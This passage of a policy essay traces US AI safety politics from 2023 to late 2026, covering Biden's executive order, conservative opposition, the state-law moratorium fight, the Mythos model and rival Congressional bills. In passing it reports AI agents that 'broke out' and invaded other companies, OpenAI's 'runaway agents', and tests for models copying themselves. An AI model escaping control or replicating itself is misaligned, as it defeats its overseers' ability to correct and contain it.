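Senator Josh Hawley had been sceptical of regulators at the May 2023 hearing, but four months later he and Richard Blumenthal proposed a framework under which an independent oversight body would issue licences, as Inside Privacy explained. Companies would need a licence to work on models like GPT-4, or on risky uses such as face recognition, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). They would also have to test their models before release and disclose later failures.

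According to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, the framework's five parts also included legal liability for harm (the remedy Hawley had preferred in May), national security and the protection of children. A conservative could support these three parts without any interest in effective altruism. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, "wholeheartedly" backed the licences in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

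Like Hawley, two of the three senators helping the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation were Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senator Mitt Romney, also a Republican, said expert testimony that September had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October. Its strictest part told the Commerce Department to start collecting reports within 90 days from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer had to tell the government:

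- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work;
- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed when testers tried to make it misbehave, including whether it could help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

Until the department wrote its own definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order didn't require anyone to get permission to train or release a model, so it was much milder than Hawley's plan.

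A president normally needs authority from Congress to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents speed up and expand supplies for national defence, as the law firm Covington (2023) explained. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called this a significant overreach because earlier presidents had used the act to deal with shortages of physical goods. The government could answer that the act also lets it collect information from industry. But the objection was about presidential power as much as AI, and a less demanding reporting rule would not have resolved it.

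The rest of the order covered much more than frontier models. One of the eight principles in section 2 tied AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cited an earlier Biden order on racial equity. Another called for workers to have a say through collective bargaining. These passages mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, but a Republican looking for Democratic politics in the order could easily find it there.

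Fortune (2024) reported that soon after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Trump began signalling that he would scrap it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of other Biden measures. Three days later he signed a new order that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

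Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan support for legislation. Green-Lowe, who wanted far stricter rules than Thierer did, made a similar complaint. Neither could show that Congress would have passed a law, and Hawley and Blumenthal's framework had no detailed bill behind it when Biden signed the order.

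### What conservatives objected to

The timing suggests that talk of extinction did not drive Republicans away. Hawley proposed licences a little over three months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, when such talk was at its height. The platform's promise to repeal Biden's order cited left-wing ideas and lost innovation and did not mention extinction. Trump did reject the warnings outright in September 2026, when he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*), but by then he had opposed Biden's order for nearly three years.

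Biden's name on the AI order explains more, because it made repeal easy for Trump to promise. The order's passages on equity also gave Trump a reason for repeal that his voters already knew. Still, he revoked so many of Biden's orders at once that he might well have revoked a version limited to biological weapons and stolen model weights too.

Many conservatives also distrusted regulation long before anyone proposed it for AI. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told TIME that the order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators". The investor Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, attacked attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" and promised to support like-minded candidates. Both men objected to the safety provisions themselves, so removing the passages on equity would not have satisfied them.

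Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of this argument at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He wanted to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference (quoted in Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute welcomed the break with earlier summits, where it thought "anti-innovation interest groups" had tried to slow or pause AI.

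Vance was more careful than his most famous line suggests. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he said he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". His main complaint was that too much caution would kill an industry "just as it's taking off". A conservative could have said the same about rules on drugs or banks. Advocates had not created this attitude, though they could have made their proposals cheaper.

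### The network in Washington

The advocates had much more control over how they funded people in Washington. In October 2023, the same month as Biden's order, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

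One congressional fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Politico also described an email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND said the draft was not final, but the request looked bad given that RAND had received $15 million from Open Philanthropy.

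Conservatives later made more of the story than its contents supported. Rounds and Young, both Republicans, also had Horizon fellows. The main critics quoted in the story, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from bias and misinformation, which few Republicans considered a priority. Congress allows outside groups to pay fellows, and Horizon listed its fellows on its website. Horizon said it did not choose them for their views on AI or send them to particular offices. However, an earlier Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks.

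Politico described Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the man who had made effective altruism famous. He had been one of the Democrats' largest donors in 2022 and was on trial for fraud when the story appeared. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story for conservative readers and called Open Philanthropy "left-wing". In August 2024, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* listed Bankman-Fried first among the billionaires who had backed the AI safety movement.

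David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took this furthest. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, and that he brought up Bankman-Fried again. The accusation had some truth to it, since Moskovitz gave heavily to Democrats as well as to AI safety, and Bankman-Fried's foundation had funded safety groups before FTX collapsed. But by the time Sacks said this, Bankman-Fried had been bankrupt for three years and in custody for more than two, and was no longer funding advocacy.

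Sacks opposed most AI regulation, so he would probably have opposed the advocates' laws whoever funded them, but the network made his case easier to argue. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Open Philanthropy could have published a list of the congressional offices where it was paying salaries, at almost no cost. It could also have sought conservative donors to fund some of the fellows.

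### The moratorium on state laws

The strongest evidence that conservatives had not rejected all rules on AI came in the summer of 2025. In May the House passed Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Republicans then helped defeat the ban.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would otherwise have voted no. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported "American AI dominance" but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Hawley and two other Republican senators, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, also opposed the moratorium.

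Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium on state AI regulation by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and add exemptions. Steve Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "you just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade". Blackburn dropped the compromise and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

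The margin exaggerates how many senators cared. Mark Beall, who lobbied against the ban, recalled that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there", and senators who had wanted the ban then voted to remove it. Most of the Republicans Woolf quotes had worries other than extinction. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, feared the ban would threaten a new law protecting children, and Greene objected that it violated states' rights. Some Republicans did start to worry more about AI itself during the fight, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*.

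Religious conservatives had different reasons. In May a group of Christian ministers asked the White House to ensure that AI accelerated "responsibly", and said they did not want it to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme, called building something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could take up. A safety test would satisfy the ministers more easily than Allen, who objects to the goal even if engineers could reach it safely.

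Trump didn't accept the defeat, and in December 2025 he issued an order seeking ways to override state laws without Congress. He told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state rules (White House, 2025). Both agencies had to consult Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, the post Sacks held. Some Republicans kept resisting. In a June 2026 debate, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah boasted of her part in opposing the White House on preemption (Deseret News, 2026). A committee funded by Anthropic had spent nearly $1 million to support her.

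### Voters, populists and investors

"Conservatives" were therefore at least three groups, and the advocates had lost only one of them completely.

| Group | Main concerns | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Republican voters | The speed of AI development, misuse, and losing to China | Elections, though AI was rarely a priority before 2026 |
| Populists such as Bannon, Hawley and Allen | Children, jobs, religion and the power of technology companies | Strong in the Senate vote of 2025, weaker in the White House |
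| Technology investors such as Sacks, Andreessen and Horowitz | Rules that slow companies down or protect the largest ones | Direct access to the president and large campaign funds |

Republican voters were open to caution well before Trump repealed Biden's order. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and racing ahead so that no other country would get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that three quarters of Republicans chose caution, the same share as among Democrats. The question's wording favored that answer, since few people will say they oppose being careful.

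Pollsters later asked harder questions. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of adults said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". If Republicans were 30 per cent of the sample, at least 53 per cent of them supported the requirement. That minimum assumes that all of the 14 per cent who did not support it were Republicans, which leaves 16 of the 30 points. The true figure was almost certainly higher, because the 14 per cent must have included some Democrats and independents.

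Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, found that 64 per cent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI and 26 per cent wanted to leave it to the free market. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported that a July survey had found support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test.

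China divides voters much more than safety testing does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to accept a slowdown that might let other countries catch up, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to stay ahead. Extinction framing may have hurt the advocates with Republicans, who could believe the warning and still reject the remedy if it required America to stop first.

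### The right divides in 2026

By 2026 the populists were openly fighting the investors. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organise the rally before the January 2021 Capitol riot, became one of the best-known conservatives in that fight, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). In September Bannon joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in calling for more oversight of AI (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*). Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks.

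Sacks, who had left the White House by then, told the companies calling for a slowdown to slow down themselves, arguing that they didn't need Washington to force their competitors to do the same. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium, though he wanted a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the companies. Sacks's argument is a fair challenge to any company that says it is going too fast, but it ignores the companies' claim that none of them could safely slow down alone.

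In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, the political writer Lind (2026) made a more thoughtful case against new rules. He compared the alarm over AI with the alarm over Covid, under the subheading "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". The comparison was likely to persuade the American right, which associates Covid with experts whose warnings led to closed schools and businesses. Lind thought existing law could deal with most dangers if legislators modified it where necessary. He argued that a single law on AI made no sense because its uses in medicine, commerce and defence had little in common. He pointed out that Trump and Lina Khan, who had run the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had both just said that existing law covered harmful AI.

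The comparison to Covid restrictions is a fair warning against adopting permanent powers in a panic. It describes what most advocates wanted less well, since those restrictions applied to everybody and the FRONTIER Act would apply to a handful of companies. Lind's reliance on existing law has the same gap as Jeremy Howard's plan to regulate only products. Courts can punish a company after an attack but are poorly placed to test its model beforehand.

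The midterm elections that November did not settle the argument. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) found that most of the Republicans supported by the Anthropic-funded safety network lost, while the Democrats it supported won. The investors' network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so a Republican could easily have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, had said after Amodei's warning that "we must slow down development". He also lost, despite about $1 million from a group that favours the AI industry.

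Gage also reports an exit poll that matters more to Republican politicians, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Leicht was right in early 2025 that safety polled well but won no votes. The exit poll suggests this had begun to change, although many of those voters were probably thinking of a data centre near their homes.

### Speaking Republican

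After Trump's election, many advocates decided to "learn to speak Republican", mostly by talking about AI security instead of AI safety. Leicht used two invented names to illustrate the problem with changing the label but not the positions. If Paulus, head of AI security, asks Congress to limit open models and warns about loss of control, people will soon notice how much he resembles Saulus, the former head of AI safety. Paulus will then be asked what has changed, and he can't admit that he chose the word "security" to appeal to Republicans.

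Some advocates had also added tougher export controls and better-protected data centres to their demands. Leicht thought this had not helped, because they had dropped none of their other demands. Many still warned against an arms race with China and against treating AI as a military matter, which is unusual for security hawks. In his view, they had to give something up to win bipartisan support, and a new name would mean nothing until they did. That May, he returned to the subject in an essay listed in *Political Strategy*, warning that obvious opportunism could hurt AI policy in both parties.

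The fate of the American AI Safety Institute broadly supports him. The Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its job to focus on standards and national security, and the institute survived. But the government made those changes, and it did not need to convince anyone that it was sincere.

A few senators made a security argument for AI oversight before Trump's return. In April 2024, Romney and three colleagues, one of them a Republican, proposed oversight limited to AI that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. That December they turned the proposal into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Its title was likely to appeal to Republicans, but Congress's term ended two weeks later and Romney retired, so the bill was never properly tested. Advocates could have put more effort into a similar proposal in 2023, when Hawley was asking for licences and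 Biden had not yet signed anything on AI.

Safety advocates could also have honestly presented much of what they wanted as national security policy. Stolen model weights and engineered viruses are national security threats, and Biden's reporting rules already relied on a defence law. Loss of control is harder to fit under that heading, but one reader of Leicht's essay argued that it belongs there too. The reader distinguished safety, which concerns harm we might do to others, from security, which concerns harm others might do to us, and reasoned that an AI outside human control could threaten the state itself.

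An argument becomes dishonest when it hides what the speaker is asking for. An advocate who wants a worldwide halt can't honestly tell a Republican office that his plan will keep America ahead of China. Nor can he honestly invoke child safety only to get a pandemic rule passed. Saying whatever works on one audience can also alienate others. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Allen told a hard-right crowd that AI agents were "algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). The agents had broken out, but an advocate who repeated the comparison would insult millions of people and lose most of his allies on the left.

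Opponents of the moratorium could all give their real reasons because they were asking the Senate for the same vote. Governor Sanders wanted to keep her state's powers, Paxton wanted to protect children, and the Future of Life Institute wanted states to be able to regulate frontier models.

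## How far the errors explain the retreat

The alliance that defeated the moratorium in July 2025 included many conservatives whom the advocates had supposedly driven away. One vote is not enough to show how much the advocates' mistakes hurt them, and the eight cases went wrong in different ways.

| Case | What went wrong | What it allegedly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Asked for too much, too soon | Credibility with companies and officials |
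| Company leaders | Unreliable allies | A reputation for independence |
| Quarrel with AI ethics researchers | Lost possible allies, though some were never available | Support on the left |
| Licensing and open weights | Asked for too much, with thresholds that were too low | The goodwill of open-model developers |
| Biological weapons | Weak evidence | The trust of some legislators |
| EU AI Act | Mostly timing, since ChatGPT appeared halfway through the negotiations | The high-risk rules, now postponed |
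| SB 1047 | Asked for too much in the first draft, and came two years before the attack on Hugging Face | The bill itself |
| Conservative support | Poor choice of funders and allies, with an election a year away | Biden's order and Republican votes |

When advocates asked for too much, they usually corrected themselves. The Future of Life Institute left the deadline out of its 2025 statement, the Center for AI Policy raised its thresholds within months, and Wiener removed the perjury clause. Opponents kept quoting the first version each time. People who felt threatened by these texts read them as plans, though the drafters seem to have treated them as starting points for negotiation.

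Bad luck is a weaker excuse for Biden's executive order than for the EU's AI Act. EU lawmakers could not control when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but policymakers in Washington knew that an election was coming and that the next president could revoke the order.

### Acting early or being believed

Most of these cases involved a difficulty that better drafting would not have removed. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can change a technology's course cheaply while it is young, but they can't yet see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, changing course is slow and expensive.

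Advocates in 2023 chose to act early, so they had to ask officials to trust a forecast. Newsom wanted "empirical evidence", and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 called its concerns hypothetical. Both objections resulted from the choice to act early. The misuse of the classroom exercise on pandemic viruses looks like an attempt to avoid relying on a forecast.

A simple calculation shows when an early campaign is worth the risk. Suppose a testing law would prevent 100 units of harm if passed before the first serious incident and 60 if passed afterwards. The early bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the later one has 50 per cent.

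Waiting: 0.5 × 60 = 30

Trying early, then again after a defeat: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 37

Trying early is the better strategy, but only if the first defeat does little harm to the second attempt. If legislators remember the advocates as alarmists, the later bill's chance of passing falls from 50 per cent to some lower figure *p*, and the two strategies are equal when 10 + 54*p* = 30, or *p* ≈ 0.37. An early campaign would still have been worthwhile if it cut the later chance to 40 per cent, but not if it cut it to 30 per cent.

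The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Clark and Leicht think failed early campaigns do lasting damage, while the people who wanted bolder demands think such campaigns do little or none.

### The retreat in other places

If American advocates brought the retreat on themselves, governments that never faced such a campaign should have kept to their plans. Britain is a poor test of this because advocates had at least as much access there as in Washington, but its record is still useful. When the government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would keep studying weapons and cyberattacks, the advocates' subjects, but would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which were the ethics researchers' subjects. The institute still tests frontier models before release, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier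 Model Security, Early Government Access*, judge its role more firmly established than anything in the American framework. But Labour, which had won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, postponed the bill.

Canada and Australia come closer to a fair test of how far the errors explain the retreat, since neither had a campaign on the British or American scale, although Bengio works in Montreal. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, and the next government's AI minister promised a lighter approach. Australia proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 but decided fifteen months later to rely mainly on existing law. South Korea, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in December 2024.

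This counts against the charge, but not decisively. Governments watch each other, and after January 2025 several of them had trade reasons to avoid annoying Trump. If the advocates had caused the American retreat, they might have indirectly caused some of the others.

Governments also weakened many rules that had nothing to do with extinction, and these are a more useful comparison. Trump revoked the civil rights and labour passages of Biden's AI order along with its safety rules, and three days later he revoked Biden's order on cryptocurrency. In August 2025, Colorado postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination, and the EU's simplification drive included the rules on cookie banners.

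The same thing happened in a 2026 proposal that safety-minded legislators wrote themselves. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the proposal would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. A general reluctance to regulate technology explains this pattern better than hostility toward people who talk about extinction. One exception was the federal law on intimate images, which addressed a harm whose victims every legislator could picture.

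### The reasons opponents gave

Opponents who were reacting to the advocates' mistakes might be expected to have mentioned them. Officials mostly gave other reasons.

| Decision | Reason given at the time | Link to the advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Republican promise to repeal Biden's order, July 2024 | Left-wing ideas and lost innovation | Indirect |
| Newsom's veto, September 2024 | SB 1047 covered only the largest models, ignored their uses and lacked evidence | Direct, since they sponsored the bill |
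| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Too much caution would kill a young industry | Their general message, but no particular act |
| EU proposal to delay the high-risk rules, November 2025 | Missing technical standards | None |
| Trump's cancellation of a draft AI order, May 2026 | America's lead over China | None |

The technology industry's objection to Biden's order was also practical. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that industry groups threatened to challenge the order, which required companies to share information with the government.

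People outside the executive branch did cite the advocates' actions, and some did so early. Andreessen attacked the company leaders' motives in June 2023, open-model developers attacked the low thresholds that summer, and the leaders of the House Science Committee complained about weak research in December. Those complaints therefore can't have been invented afterward. But Sacks did not allege a billionaires' plot until ten months after Trump had revoked Biden's order, although Politico had described the funding network in October 2023.

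Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A senator is unlikely to say publicly that a lobbyist was irritating, and may cite competition with China when the real reason is that donors objected. But critics who say the pause letter turned governments against regulation should be able to find officials who said so at the time, and very few such statements are on record.

The main rival explanations for the retreat are the 2024 election, industry lobbying, competition with China, and the absence of the predicted disasters. All four could have contributed at once, and advocates would have faced them even if they had made no mistakes.

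### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Events in 2026 offered another test. If the advocates had used up officials' trust for good, the next warning should have failed as well.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it would restrict access to trusted partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the alarm that followed. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, director of the president's National Economic Council, suggested a licensing scheme modelled on drug approval, although a year earlier the administration had been trying to stop states from regulating AI at all.

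The licensing idea was dropped. Officials instead drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, and invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Trump cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. On 2 June he signed, without a ceremony, a revised order that cut the maximum early-access period to 30 days.

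According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks secured the shorter period, and he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. Others in the discussions had wanted compulsory testing. The account comes from an unnamed source and flatters Sacks, though nobody disputes that he was involved.

The order itself gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

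1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on a model.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

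Biden's order had required developers to report their safety tests. Trump's order had no requirements, but it included a request, absent from Biden's, that developers hand over a model before release. It dealt only with hacking, whereas Biden's had covered biological weapons and models that might copy themselves.

Observers disagreed about what the order meant. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) said fear of the new models had led the White House to "reverse course". Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the shorter review period the industry's "latest victory". CSIS thought Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach, and noted that the main developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models.

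The order was legally weaker than the one Trump had revoked. But the word "voluntary" may understate its force, because Levi and colleagues expected companies that stayed out to risk losing government contracts and early access to others' models. An administration that had come to office rejecting "hand-wringing about safety" now wanted its intelligence agencies to examine models before release, having changed its mind about at least one danger within two months of seeing it.

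### From stalled talks to stronger bills

Congress was slower. Two days after Trump signed the order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and fined them up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

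Safety groups objected to that exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought the bill offered too little to justify overriding the states. His group was turning down part of what advocates had requested in 2023 because it would have meant giving up too much state authority, which a beaten movement would be unlikely to do.

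In September, just after Anthropic's Jacob Coxon resigned with his warning about extinction, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the bill would have required developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could have blocked a release, subject to a challenge in federal court, and the bill would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed who would run the safety tests.

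Members of Congress made other proposals too. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for loss of control, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", the phrase that had badly hurt SB 1047. The Republican senator John Kennedy, whose question about being king for a day had prompted Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, wanted one too.

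None of the bills had enough support. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Johnson gives competition with China as his reason for rejecting a moratorium. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. By 29 September the Senate talks had stopped. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

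On the same day, Trump signed an accord with executives from six companies. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty. In early December the companies accepted deadlines to hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

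The accord resembles the promises Biden obtained in July 2023, with dates added, and is no easier to enforce. But the president had now asked for outside audits, one of the provisions California had dropped after SB 1047.

The three bills on the table in early December went much further than the September drafts. Hashim and colleagues set out the differences.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who checks the models | Control over release |
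|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |

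Schiff's bill would create the kind of licence that Altman and Hawley each proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the June draft and the Senate negotiators' plan would have.

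None is close to becoming law. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Moran and two Democrats are forming a House group on AI safety. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, doubts that Congress will pass one, because he thinks it will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

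### The attacks of September 2026

While the Senate was negotiating, opponents attacked the safety groups. Coxon had announced his resignation on 8 September in a thread that drew more than 173 million views. Johnston sorted the hostile posts that followed into nine lines of attack. Besides the familiar ones about doomers and the "woke left", they included criticism of METR, one of the groups that had investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, and the argument that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. All nine predated the resignation, but their use jumped immediately after it.

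Johnston found other promoters besides Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm and the White House. They included two more groups that oppose regulation, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism" at about the time Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

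Johnston's findings are decent evidence of who spread the attacks, but they do little to show that anyone coordinated them. He searched for hostile posts by keyword, so he was bound to find hostile accounts, and people with the same interests can say the same things without coordinating. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, a few of them on the left.

Some of the criticism was substantive. Matthew Petti argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly" and deprive the public of tools to defend itself. He also repeated Torres's argument that AI companies and the people who fear them share the same vision of the future. Howard had made the monopoly argument three years earlier, and the advocates still have no complete answer to it.

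Opponents effectively used the advocates' mistakes against them, especially their reliance on a few donors and their closeness to Anthropic. But the advocates had made those mistakes years earlier, and the attacks surged when regulation suddenly looked likely. That timing suggests that the mistakes gave opponents arguments to use but were not why they opposed regulation.

The attacks may have helped to stall the Senate talks, which stopped within three weeks. But the senators blamed disagreements about the text and state laws, and the short time left before the election. Any fear the attacks caused among legislators had worn off by December.

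### Events against advocacy

The order of events in 2026 supports the view that visible danger moves governments more than persuasion does. Advocates had warned about dangerous models for three years, and a Republican White House acted within two months of Mythos. The advocates' message had hardly changed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent, the kind of statement that critics say ruined the cause in 2023. This time politicians in both parties called for action. According to polling that Johnston cites, the subject gained more importance for the public in a week than in the previous year.

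However, events and advocacy are hard to separate. Officials learned about Mythos because Anthropic, where many people share the advocates' fears, chose to announce what Mythos could do and to hold it back. Coxon's resignation was itself an act of persuasion. The government could also turn to the testing institute that advocates had helped to win in 2023 and that it had kept. The SAFE AI Act would give that institute new powers. The December bills contain audits, compulsory tests and powers to block a release, all of which advocates had drafted long before most legislators wanted them. Those drafts might have gone unused without Mythos, but they saved Congress from having to start from scratch.

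The recovery is also incomplete, and the gaps may reflect lasting damage. Only one Republican has signed on to any of the December bills. Johnson and Trump remain opposed, and the clause against licensing in the June order shows how strongly the president's circle still resists that idea. They cite China and distrust of regulation, but they might have been easier to persuade if the cause had fewer ties to Democratic donors.

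A recovery in 2026 also cannot show that the mistakes did no harm in 2024. Since January 2025 the federal government has had no binding safety rules for frontier developers, and a better campaign might have shortened that period. The second attempt still has a chance, but nobody can say whether the failures of 2023 and 2024 cut that chance from 50 per cent to 40, to 30, or not at all.
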